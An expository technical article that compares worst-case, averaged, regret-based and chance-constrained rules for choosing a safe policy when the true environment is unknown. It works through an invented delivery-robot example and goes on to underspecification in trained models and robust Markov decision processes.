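# Worst-case, chance-constrained and averaged safety when the true environment is unknown

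## One policy, several possible environments

Engineers often have to fix how an automated system will behave before they know exactly what environment it will face. A robot may learn to drive in a simulator before working in a real building. Similarly, a hospital chooses a treatment protocol before the patients arrive. Several possible environments may fit everything the designers know, and the same instructions can work well in one and badly in another. The designers then need a rule for combining these results into one judgement. They can use the worst result, the average weighted by probability, whether a standard holds in all but a small share of cases, or the largest shortfall from what full knowledge would have allowed. These rules often lead to different judgements. They come from decision theory, robust optimisation (the search for decisions that hold up when some inputs are wrong)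 and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward.

Sometimes a policy must be chosen before the true environment is known, even though the environment will be known by the time the policy is used. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, describe a rescue team preparing for a disaster area without knowing which routes are blocked. The team will learn the layout by inspecting the area on arrival, but it can't write a new plan then because it has to train its people and get its protocols approved beforehand. If the team can prepare only one plan, that plan has to serve every layout.

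### States, actions and reward

The standard model of a problem like this is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) builds it from states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a starting point. For a delivery robot, a state could record where the robot is and what it carries, and the actions could be to speed up, slow down, turn or stop. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. On a wet floor, for example, braking might stop the robot nine times in ten and make it skid one time in ten. Each step also yields a numerical reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

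A policy is a rule that says what the agent (here, the robot) does in each situation. It may be a simple lookup from state to action, it may randomise, and it may depend on everything the agent has seen so far. The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here π is the policy and P the transition probabilities. The reward earned now is $r_0$, the reward one step from now is $r_1$, and so on. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all the ways events could unfold. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1; at γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the total.

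A policy can earn a high return and still crash occasionally, if it makes enough quick deliveries. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore add a safety constraint, a condition that a policy must meet however much reward it earns. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common forms. Two of them recur constantly. One caps the expected total of some cost, such as the number of collisions, and the other caps the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) covers both and notes that they are not equivalent. Suppose one robot hits a single shelf in 2% of its runs and another hits ten shelves in 0.2% of its runs. Both average 0.02 collisions per run, yet the first is ten times as likely to have a collision at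 all. The probability of at least one collision can never exceed the expected number of collisions, so a cap on the expected number also caps the probability, but the reverse does not hold.

### Chance and ignorance

The return already averages over the randomness of individual runs, but not over uncertainty about which transition probabilities are true. The first kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric and the second epistemic, terms that *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces to the Latin for rolling dice and the Greek for knowledge. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates the difference with a coin. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, and more tosses will not help. If the coin is unfamiliar and has been tossed only a few times, they also don't know whether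 it is biased, which a thousand tosses would largely resolve.

Whether something counts as luck or missing information depends on the model. Anyone who knew the full physical state of a coin in the air could predict its landing better than chance, so what looked like luck would turn out to be missing information. A wet patch on a warehouse floor can likewise be treated as bad luck or as an unchecked fact about the building, depending on what the designers include in their model.

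Designers who don't know the true Markov decision process usually represent their uncertainty as a collection of possible processes. A candidate environment is a full specification of how the world could respond to the agent, consistent with what the designers know. The uncertainty set is the collection of candidates that a rule takes into account. Lutz and colleagues work with a finite list of candidates. Grand-Clément also describes continuous sets, such as all transition probabilities within a small distance of the frequencies in a historical dataset.

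Guarding against bad luck in a known environment requires a different calculation from guarding against ignorance of which environment is the true one. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference as an order of operations. Let ρ be a risk measure, meaning any function that reduces a distribution of possible results to one number. A designer guarding against bad luck applies ρ to the distribution of total rewards across runs in a single known environment. A designer guarding against ignorance first computes the expected return in each candidate environment, then applies ρ to the distribution of those expected returns. The rules compared here take the second approach.

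The true environment may be fixed, or it may change from step to step. The example below assumes it is fixed, so a robot that arrives at a bad site stays there. A policy with a memory could then work out where it was from its first few skids, and adjust. Lutz and colleagues exclude such policies from their study because they consider a policy that can identify its environment and branch accordingly to be several policies in one.

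### A delivery robot at three possible sites

A company is about to send a delivery robot to one of three sites. It believes the site is A with probability 0.90, B with probability 0.08 and C with probability 0.02, and it must load one policy before it learns which site it is. The Fast policy drives at full speed. Careful slows down at corners and ramps. Halt keeps the robot parked and leaves the parcels to human couriers, which is worth 50 at every site. The policies don't adapt after arrival, and the company cannot mix them. The numbers are invented.

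| Return | Site A (0.90) | Site B (0.08) | Site C (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 60 | −400 |
| Careful | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each entry averages over the random outcomes at that site. Fast would earn −400 at site C on average, not just in one unlucky run.

**Averaging.** The averaging rule, often called Bayesian, weights each return by the probability of its site. Fast scores 0.90 × 100 + 0.08 × 60 + 0.02 × (−400), which is 90 + 4.8 − 8 = 86.8. Careful scores 78.4 and Halt scores 50, so the rule selects Fast. The possible disaster at site C lowers Fast's average by only 8 points.

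**The worst case.** Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, the designer chooses the policy with the highest minimum return. The minimum returns are −400 for Fast, 40 for Careful and 50 for Halt, so the designer chooses Halt. Grand-Clément describes the rule as a game in which the designer picks a policy, then an adversary, sometimes called Nature, picks the environment where that policy's return is lowest. The rule doesn't use the environments' probabilities, so Site C would count just as much at one chance in a million, as long as it stayed in the uncertainty set.

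**Regret** is the gap, within one environment, between a policy's return and the best possible return. With only three policies available, the best returns are 100 at A, 70 at B and 50 at C. Fast therefore has regrets of 0, 10 and 450 at the three sites, Careful has 20, 0 and 10, and Halt has 50, 20 and 0. The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 450 for Fast, 20 for Careful and 50 for Halt, so the rule selects Careful. Like the worst-case rule, it ignores the probabilities, but it takes into account the 50 points Halt gives up at site A, which the worst-case rule does not. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) attributes the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, describing it as suggested "though not endorsed" by him.

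**A standard for most environments.** A chance-constrained rule requires a policy to meet a standard in all environments except a set with a small, stated total probability. Applied to return, the rule selects the policy that can guarantee the highest return with, say, 95% probability.

| Return guaranteed with probability at least | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 60 | −400 |
| Careful | 80 | 70 | 40 |
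| Halt | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Choice | Fast | Careful | Halt |

The answer changes with the sites the company may leave out. At 90% it can disregard both B and C, because their probabilities add up to exactly 10%. At 95% it can disregard C but not both. At 99% it can disregard neither, because even C's probability is above 1%, so the answer is the same as for the worst case. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the same scale, in which a permitted failure share of zero gives the worst-case return and a share of one half gives the median.

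**The tail average.** A guarantee of this kind doesn't depend on how bad the results are in the share of environments it leaves out. The tail average, or CVaR (conditional value at risk), is the average result over a stated worst share of environments. Here the worst 5% consists of all of site C (2%) and 3 of site B's 8 percentage points. Fast therefore averages (0.02 × (−400) + 0.03 × 60) / 0.05 = −124. Careful averages 58 and Halt 50, so the choice is Careful. Over the worst 2%, which is site C alone, the choice is Halt.

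### Adding a limit on harm

Now suppose that the company also estimates how likely each policy is to injure someone during a run, and sets a limit of 2%.

| Probability of harm | Site A | Site B | Site C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1% | 1% | 40% | 0.97% | 40% |
| Careful | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.091% | 1.5% |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fast comfortably meets the limit if the limit applies to the average harm rate, but exceeds it by a factor of twenty if it applies to the worst site. The average, 0.97%, combines the chance of harm at each site with the company's uncertainty about which site it faces, and no site actually has that rate. Over a thousand runs at one site, the company should expect about 1 injury if the site is A, about 10 if it is B and about 400 if it is C. With more runs, the observed rate would approach the rate for that site, not the average.

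The phrase "chance constraint" can refer to either kind of uncertainty. The 2% limit concerns luck within a site. The company could also allow for ignorance about the site by requiring harm to stay below 2% at sites with a combined probability of at least 95%. Fast would then pass, because it meets the limit at A and B, whose combined probability is 98%. It would fail if the threshold were 99% instead of 95%.

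A designer can judge reward and safety by different rules. If the company wants the highest average return among policies that respect the harm limit at every site, Fast is excluded and Careful is best, with an average return of 78.4 against 50 for Halt. If it judges return by the worst case as well, Halt is best, with 50 against 40 for Careful. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) defines one objective that applies the worst case to cost alone and another that applies it to both cost and return. The cost-only objective uses the expected return in a single reference environment, but a variant in the paper's experiments averages return over the uncertainty set, as the company does in the first case. The paper recommends the cost-only version where changes in the environment are likely to affect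 safety much more than performance.

More recent papers also differ in whether they apply the worst case to return as well as safety. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) block any behaviour that would break a safety requirement under the worst transition probabilities in the set, and let the agent maximise ordinary expected return with the behaviour still allowed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) uses the worst case for both safety and return.

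### The rules side by side

In the table, R(π, e) is the return of policy π in environment e, H(π, e) is the probability that π causes harm in e, $p_e$ is the probability that e is the true environment, and R*(e) is the best possible return in e. "Out" marks a policy that breaks the harm limit.

| Rule | Formula | Fast | Careful | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $\max_\pi \sum_e p_e R(\pi,e)$ | 86.8 | 78.4 | 50 | Fast |
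| Worst case | $\max_\pi \min_e R(\pi,e)$ | −400 | 40 | 50 | Halt |
| Minimax regret | $\min_\pi \max_e\,[R^*(e) - R(\pi,e)]$ | 450 | 20 | 50 | Careful |
| Chance-constrained return, 90% | $\max_{\pi,y}\, y$ with $\Pr_e[R(\pi,e) \ge y] \ge 0.90$ | 100 | 80 | 50 | Fast |
| Chance-constrained return, 95% | the same with 0.95 | 60 | 70 | 50 | Careful |
| Chance-constrained return, 99% | the same with 0.99 | −400 | 40 | 50 | Halt |
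| Tail average, worst 5% | $\max_\pi$ of the mean of $R(\pi,e)$ over the worst 5% | −124 | 58 | 50 | Careful |
| Average return, average harm limit | $\max_\pi \sum_e p_e R(\pi,e)$ with $\sum_e p_e H(\pi,e) \le 0.02$ | 86.8 | 78.4 | 50 | Fast |
| Average return, chance-constrained harm limit, 95% | $\max_\pi \sum_e p_e R(\pi,e)$ with $\Pr_e[H(\pi,e) \le 0.02] \ge 0.95$ | 86.8 | 78.4 | 50 | Fast |
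| Average return, worst-case harm limit | $\max_\pi \sum_e p_e R(\pi,e)$ with $\max_e H(\pi,e) \le 0.02$ | Out | 78.4 | 50 | Careful |
| Worst-case return, worst-case harm limit | $\max_\pi \min_e R(\pi,e)$ with $\max_e H(\pi,e) \le 0.02$ | Out | 40 | 50 | Halt |

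## What training data leave undecided

In the delivery example, the company starts with a list of three possible sites. Designers usually have to build such a list from data, expert judgement or a simulator. Data can shorten the list when the candidates predict different observations, but more observations cannot distinguish between two candidates that predict the same ones.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

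Machine learning researchers have studied this problem mostly in trained models. They usually check a model on held-out data, a random part of the dataset that they kept out of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on held-out data. The pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a model. More formally, the risk of a model f is its average error on data from the training distribution P:

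$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

Here X is an input, Y is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. In an underspecified pipeline, many models have nearly the lowest possible risk. This is a problem when those models behave differently on data from another distribution, because the pipeline provides no basis for choosing among them.

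A model can also fail because its training data lead it to rely on the wrong feature. Some skin-cancer classifiers relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so retraining on them would tend to reproduce the fault. With underspecification, by contrast, retrained copies can fail in different ways.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing little more than the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points,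 more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

Another experiment used the language model BERT. The researchers pretrained it five times on general text, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. The ratings from all 100 copies correlated closely with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. They then checked whether each copy rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies. Some copies relied on gender far more than others, but their agreement with human ratings barely reflected this difference.

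### Whether larger language models still differ

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. Every training question fitted two rules. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, the correct rule in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the same question, but they differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Across 50 random seeds, every model scored 100% on the ordinary test. On sentences that separate the rules, the models whose behavior stabilized scored either 0% or 100%, while others kept swinging between the two during training. These models are small by current standards, and the evidence on what happens as models grow is mixed.

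Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, ran the same task on models of different sizes, with 80 seeds per setting. Three-layer models clustered around 70% on the separating sentences, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models were more consistent individually, but they didn't all learn the same rule.

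In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, using a larger model removed the split. They reset parts of two pretrained Qwen2.5 models and retrained each 80 times on text that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Copies of the half-billion-parameter model fell into two groups, one of which never learned the answer format, while copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it consistently. Model size may have helped here because the training data contained the right answer format. The question-formation examples fitted both rules equally, so even a larger model could not learn from them which rule was intended.

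Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, also found that the next-word predictions of larger models with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones, so models that agree closely on average may still differ on unusual text.

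In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on synthetic statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. The models' final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. They then taught each model a new geometric task, using questions whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the models. Choosing the model with the lowest pretraining loss would not have helped much, since only 2 of the 27 lowest-loss models were among the 15 that generalised best.

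Seeds also affect the results of safety tests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model five times on the same general-purpose instructions. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, though part of that range comes from randomness in generating the answers. There is little evidence for the largest models because training many copies of them costs too much.

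### Why more of the same data may not help

When a trained model is itself a description of an environment, each equally good model is a candidate environment. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemic forecasting. The two unknowns in their model are β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate that difference, but not β and D separately.

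Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.2 a day. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit that rate, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second. More precise early counts would give a better estimate of the growth rate without favouring either pair. Later counts would distinguish the pairs as the susceptible population shrinks, but by then the health authority may already have had to act.

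Bayes' rule shows the same thing for any two candidates. For sites A and C in the delivery example:

$$\frac{\Pr(C \mid \text{data})}{\Pr(A \mid \text{data})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{data} \mid C)}{\Pr(\text{data} \mid A)} \times \frac{\Pr(C)}{\Pr(A)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, and the last fraction is the prior odds. Suppose the company obtains driving logs from the robot's future site, but the logs contain no driving on wet ramps, and A and C differ only there. The logs are then equally probable at A and C, so the middle fraction equals 1. The odds start at 45 to 1 in favour of A (0.90 against 0.02) and remain the same after a million log entries. If the logs rule out site B, the probabilities of A and C rise to 97.8% and 2.2%, but their ratio does not change.

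The choice of policy may then depend on the probability initially given to C, which more of the same logs cannot correct. With only A and C left, Fast has a higher average return than Careful as long as C's probability is below about 4.3%. An engineer who began by giving C a probability of 2% would therefore choose Fast, while a colleague who began with 6% would choose Careful.

A few observations of a different kind could distinguish A from C. Suppose braking on a wet ramp causes a skid 10% of the time at A and 60% of the time at C. Each skid multiplies the odds in favour of C by six, so three skids in three attempts would turn odds of 45 to 1 against C into almost 5 to 1 in its favour.

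### What training behaviour can bound

An observer who tries to predict what a trained agent will do in a new setting faces the same difficulty. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume the agent has an internal model of the world and picks the action with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the training environment. The observer knows all those effects too, so the difficulty does not come from a shortage of data.

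Their example is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have what can be called controlled blood pressure. The agent then moves to patients who take a second drug that controls everyone's blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything observable in training but differ about the new patients:

| Share of patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
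|---|---|---|
| Training patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with either model prefers treatment 1 in training. On the new patients, an agent with the first model still prefers treatment 1, while an agent with the second switches to treatment 0. The observer can't tell which model the agent has. People whose blood pressure was already controlled may differ in other ways from people who need a drug to control it, and the training data don't show how people who need the drug would respond.

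The training data still limit how much the two treatments' success rates can differ. Treatment 1 worked for every training patient with controlled blood pressure, who made up 40% of the total. The other 60% might all do well or all do badly once the drug controls their blood pressure, so the success rate of treatment 1 is between 40% and 100%. Treatment 0 worked for half of those with controlled blood pressure, so its rate is between 20% and 80%. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore be from −40 to +80 percentage points. Without the training data, the range would be −100 to +100.

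An observer can rule out a decision only if another does better even when the unknown patients are counted in the least favourable way. Suppose 90% of the training patients had controlled blood pressure and the success rates among them were the same. Treatment 1 would then succeed at least 90% of the time and treatment 0 at most 55%, so the observer could be sure the agent would not choose treatment 0. The prediction depends on how much of the new situation already occurred in training.

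These limits tighten with data from additional environments, but not with more data from the same one. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that the environment has changed but not how, its behaviour in training does not rule out any decision. The limits also loosen if the agent's model is only approximately right about training. In the medical example, allowing the model's probabilities to be off by up to 0.1 widens the range to between −55 and +88 points. The limits loosen too if the agent pursues a proxy goal that only correlates with the intended one.

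### Regions around estimated probabilities

When data can't identify one environment, the designers have to decide which candidates to keep. One way is to estimate the transition probabilities from recorded experience and keep everything close to the estimate. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* gives a Bayesian procedure for this:

1. Start with a prior over the transition probabilities, update it with the recorded transitions, and draw many samples from the resulting posterior.
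2. For each state and action, average the samples to get a central estimate.
3. Measure how far each sample lies from that estimate, and set a radius that contains the required share of them.

The result is a credible region for each pair of state and action. If the designers accept a probability δ that the truth lies outside the full set, the procedure divides δ equally among the pairs. With ten states, two actions and δ = 5%, each region may exclude the truth with a probability of only 0.25%. This makes the regions large in problems with many states.

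The shape of a region matters as well as its size. In one example from the paper, two regions have about the same volume and each contains 80% of the posterior samples. Planning for the worst case guarantees a return of −0.06 with the first region and 0.16 with the second, because the second is narrower in the direction that affects the return.

A confidence region does without a prior. Its guarantee concerns the method, which must produce a region containing the truth in at least a share 1 − δ of repeated datasets. If the region limits the error in each transition probability separately, a sufficient radius is

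$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where m is the number of transition probabilities to estimate and n is the number of observations for each state and action. Ten states and two actions give m = 200. At δ = 5%, 100 observations per pair give a radius of 0.21, and 10,000 give 0.021. For a pair that nobody has observed, the region has to include every possible distribution.

Both kinds of region can miss the true environment through bad luck, which δ allows for, or through errors that δ does not cover. The prior may treat a transition as impossible, in which case the procedure permanently excludes it. The data may come from a different building. The description of the states may also be too coarse. If the robot's software records "ramp" without noting whether the ramp is wet, thousands of dry runs will count as evidence about all ramps. The region will then shrink around the behaviour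 of dry ramps and leave out site C, although nobody has tested a wet ramp.

### Ranges set by experts

Experts can narrow the possibilities that the data leave open. In the epidemic example, measurements of how long patients carry the virus help estimate D, and surveys of social contact help estimate β. Suppose clinicians say that people stay infectious for four to six days. With the growth rate still at 0.2, β must then lie between about 0.37 and 0.45, and the peak falls between roughly 12% and 19% of the population. If people actually stay infectious for ten days, the peak is 30%, which is outside that range, and the early case counts would not reveal the mistake.

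Experts can also rule out certain relationships. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) examines predictions of ten-year survival for 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Two types of model, trained on the same data, showed very different relationships between cancer stage and survival. With everything else equal, both predicted better survival at some later stages than at earlier ones, which contradicts clinical experience. The researchers asked clinicians which features should push the prediction in only one direction and built the answers into training, which did not reduce predictive performance.

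If models with and without the clinicians' constraint predict equally well, anyone who trusts the clinicians can use the constraint without losing predictive accuracy. But the test data then offer little reason to prefer either model, so they don't show that the clinicians are right. Using a separate range for each quantity carries another risk, because experts can only give ranges for quantities they have thought to include.

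### Spaces of simulated levels

Designers who train an agent in simulation can define the candidate environments through the simulator's settings. They choose what can vary, such as the floor plan, friction and number of pedestrians, and set a range or generating rule for each. Each complete combination of settings, called a level, is one candidate environment. During training, a program draws levels at random or searches for useful ones.

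The true environment may be missing from the training data because one of its values lies outside the chosen range, or because it has a feature that the simulator cannot represent. A simulator without liquids, for example, will never produce a wet ramp, however many levels it generates. The question-formation data used by Qin and colleagues have this kind of gap by design, because the process that generates the training questions never produces a question that distinguishes the two grammar rules.

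A level can also be possible but never appear in training. If 2% of levels resemble site C, a training run of 100 random levels has about a 13% chance of containing none of them. The agent then learns nothing from such levels, even though the set formally includes them.

### When the true environment is missing

Guarantees based on an uncertainty set depend on the set containing the true environment. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* explicitly assumes that the set contains the true transition probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. The return guaranteed by the worst-case rule is then a lower bound on the policy's actual return with at least that probability. The averaging rule similarly requires the true environment to have a prior probability above zero.

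Suppose the company leaves site C off its list and the robot ends up there. The worst-case rule now selects Careful, because Careful's lowest return at A and B is 70, compared with 60 for Fast and 50 for Halt. The company expects at least 70 but gets 40. Minimax regret selected Careful when C was on the list. Over A and B alone, the largest regret is 10 for Fast and 20 for Careful, so minimax regret now selects Fast, which earns −400 at C. Fast also meets the 2% harm limit at both listed sites but causes harm in 40% of runs at C.

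Under Bayes' rule, a candidate with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever data are collected. Suppose the company has given C a prior of zero, but the robot is in fact at C, where it skids on 60% of its attempts at wet ramps. The company's models predict 10% at A and 20% at B. B fits the results better than A, so with more tests the company becomes almost certain that the robot is at B, where the predicted skid rate is a third of the real one. To notice the error, the company would also have to check whether the best-fitting model predicts the results well.

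## Planning for the worst environment in the set

In the delivery example, the company could apply the worst-case rule by comparing nine returns in a table. Most real problems have too many policies to compare this way. A robot with 100 states and two actions in each has about 10³⁰ policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in the same state. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods that find the policy with the best worst case without checking every policy. Their model, the robust Markov decision process, replaces the known transition probabilities of an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of possible ones.

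Grand-Clément traces the model back to 1973. The 2005 papers made it practical by adapting dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem one step at a time. Iyengar's stated aim was to "mitigate the sensitivity of the dynamic programming optimal policy to ambiguity" in the transition probabilities (quoted in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024).

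### An opponent who picks the probabilities

The designer of a robust policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi, P)$$

where 𝒫 is the uncertainty set. The minimum is the move of the imaginary adversary from the delivery example, here called the opponent. Nobody has to believe that the world is hostile. The opponent is a way of calculating a number that the policy's return cannot fall below in any candidate environment.

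Ordinary dynamic programming gives each state a value v(s), the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to. The robust Bellman update adds a minimum over the transition probabilities:

$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \Big]$$

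Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the possible distributions of the next state s′ after action a in state s.

Suppose a robot is either running or broken. A broken robot stays broken and earns nothing, so that state has value 0. A running robot earns 10 per step at high speed and 6 at low speed. The engineers estimate that it breaks down in 5% of steps at high speed, but think the rate could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. At low speed they estimate 1%, with a range from 0 to 2%. The discount factor is 0.9, and the current guess for the value of the running state is 50. The opponent picks the highest breakdown rate for each speed:

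- High speed: 10 + 0.9 × (0.80 × 50 + 0.20 × 0) = 46
- Low speed: 6 + 0.9 × (0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 0) = 50.1

The update selects low speed and raises the value from 50 to 50.1. With the engineers' single estimates, it would give 52.75 for high speed and 50.55 for low speed, and so would select high speed. Each repetition shrinks the distance to the final value by at least a tenth, whatever the starting value. Here the value settles at 50.8, the return that low speed guarantees, compared with 35.7 for high speed.

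Once the designer fixes a policy, the opponent faces an ordinary Markov decision process too. The opponent's action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities, and its reward is the designer's loss. The usual algorithms therefore work for both players. Grand-Clément's analysis also implies that, against a policy without memory, the opponent gains nothing by changing the probabilities between visits to a state.

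### Independent choices in each state

The update assumes that the set is (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that the opponent can choose the probabilities independently for each pair of state and action. In an s-rectangular set, the opponent chooses independently for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three unknown probabilities, one for each of two actions in one state and one for the only action in another. If each can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If the second action's probability must be twice the first's, the set is only s-rectangular. If the probability in the other state must also equal the first action's, the set is not rectangular at all.

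Independence makes the problem solvable because the opponent can find the worst probabilities one state at a time, and the combination is always in the set. When two states share an unknown, the combination may fall outside the set. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a single number p governs the transitions out of two states. The worst value is p = 1 for an agent starting in the first state and p = 0 for an agent starting in the second. An update that treats the states separately would assume both values at once, although p can have only one.

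Grand-Clément also proves that rectangularity is the weakest sufficient condition, in the sense that the robust update gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are added.

Designers can always enlarge a set until it is rectangular. The guarantee stays valid, because the larger set still contains every original candidate, but it may be much too low. Suppose a robot must cross a ramp and then a corridor to deliver a parcel, and there are two candidate buildings. In one, the robot fails on the ramp 50% of the time and in the corridor 10% of the time. In the other, these figures are reversed. The robot delivers 45% of its parcels in either building (0.5 × 0.9). In the rectangular set, the opponent can combine the bad ramp with the bad corridor, which occur together in neither building,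 and the success rate falls to 25%. If another route succeeds 35% of the time in both buildings, a designer using the rectangular set would choose it, even though the first route's success rate is ten percentage points higher in both.

The gap widens as the route gets longer. If the robot has ten places to cross and exactly one is bad, it succeeds about 19% of the time, wherever the bad place is. If an opponent can make all ten places bad, the success rate falls to 0.1%.

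Even within one state, it matters whether the opponent chooses separately for each action. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a room with two doors. Door 1 opens with probability p and door 2 with probability 1 − p, and the opponent picks p. Getting through door 1 earns the robot 1, getting through door 2 earns it 2, and either ends the task. After a failed attempt the robot can try again, with a discount factor of 0.5.

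If the robot always tries the same door, the opponent can keep that door shut, so the guaranteed return is 0. If the robot picks door 1 with probability √3 − 1 (about 73%), it guarantees a return of 0.845 whatever p is. Randomising helps because the opponent can't shut both doors. An (s,a)-rectangular set would remove the link between the doors, so the opponent could shut both and no policy could guarantee more than 0.

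*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says rectangular sets are attractive mainly because they are tractable. Some less restrictive sets are also tractable, such as those in which the transitions in many states mix a few unknown distributions in known proportions and the opponent chooses each distribution independently.

### General sets and finite lists

Without such structure, even calculating the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every large instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

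Grand-Clément's proof turns a puzzle about round trips into a question about worst-case return. In a ten-town example, one-way roads join the towns, and a traveller earns 1 on each visit to the home town, including the start. The opponent chooses how likely the traveller is to take each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to 1. This condition links the opponent's choices at different towns, so the set is not rectangular. The opponent tries to lower the return by delaying each visit home. At a discount factor of 0.9, the return can't go below about 1.535, and it gets that low only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Calculating the worst case would therefore show whether such a trip exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

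A short list of candidates, like the company's three sites, avoids this difficulty because the designer can evaluate a policy in each candidate and take the lowest result. Finding the best policy can still be NP-hard, as *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows for a class of problems where evaluating a policy is easy. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove that even a roughly optimal policy can be hard to find when the set is a finite list. Costs in their model lie between 0 and 1 per step, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the total is at most 10. Finding a policy whose worst-case total is within 3.6 of the best is NP-hard.

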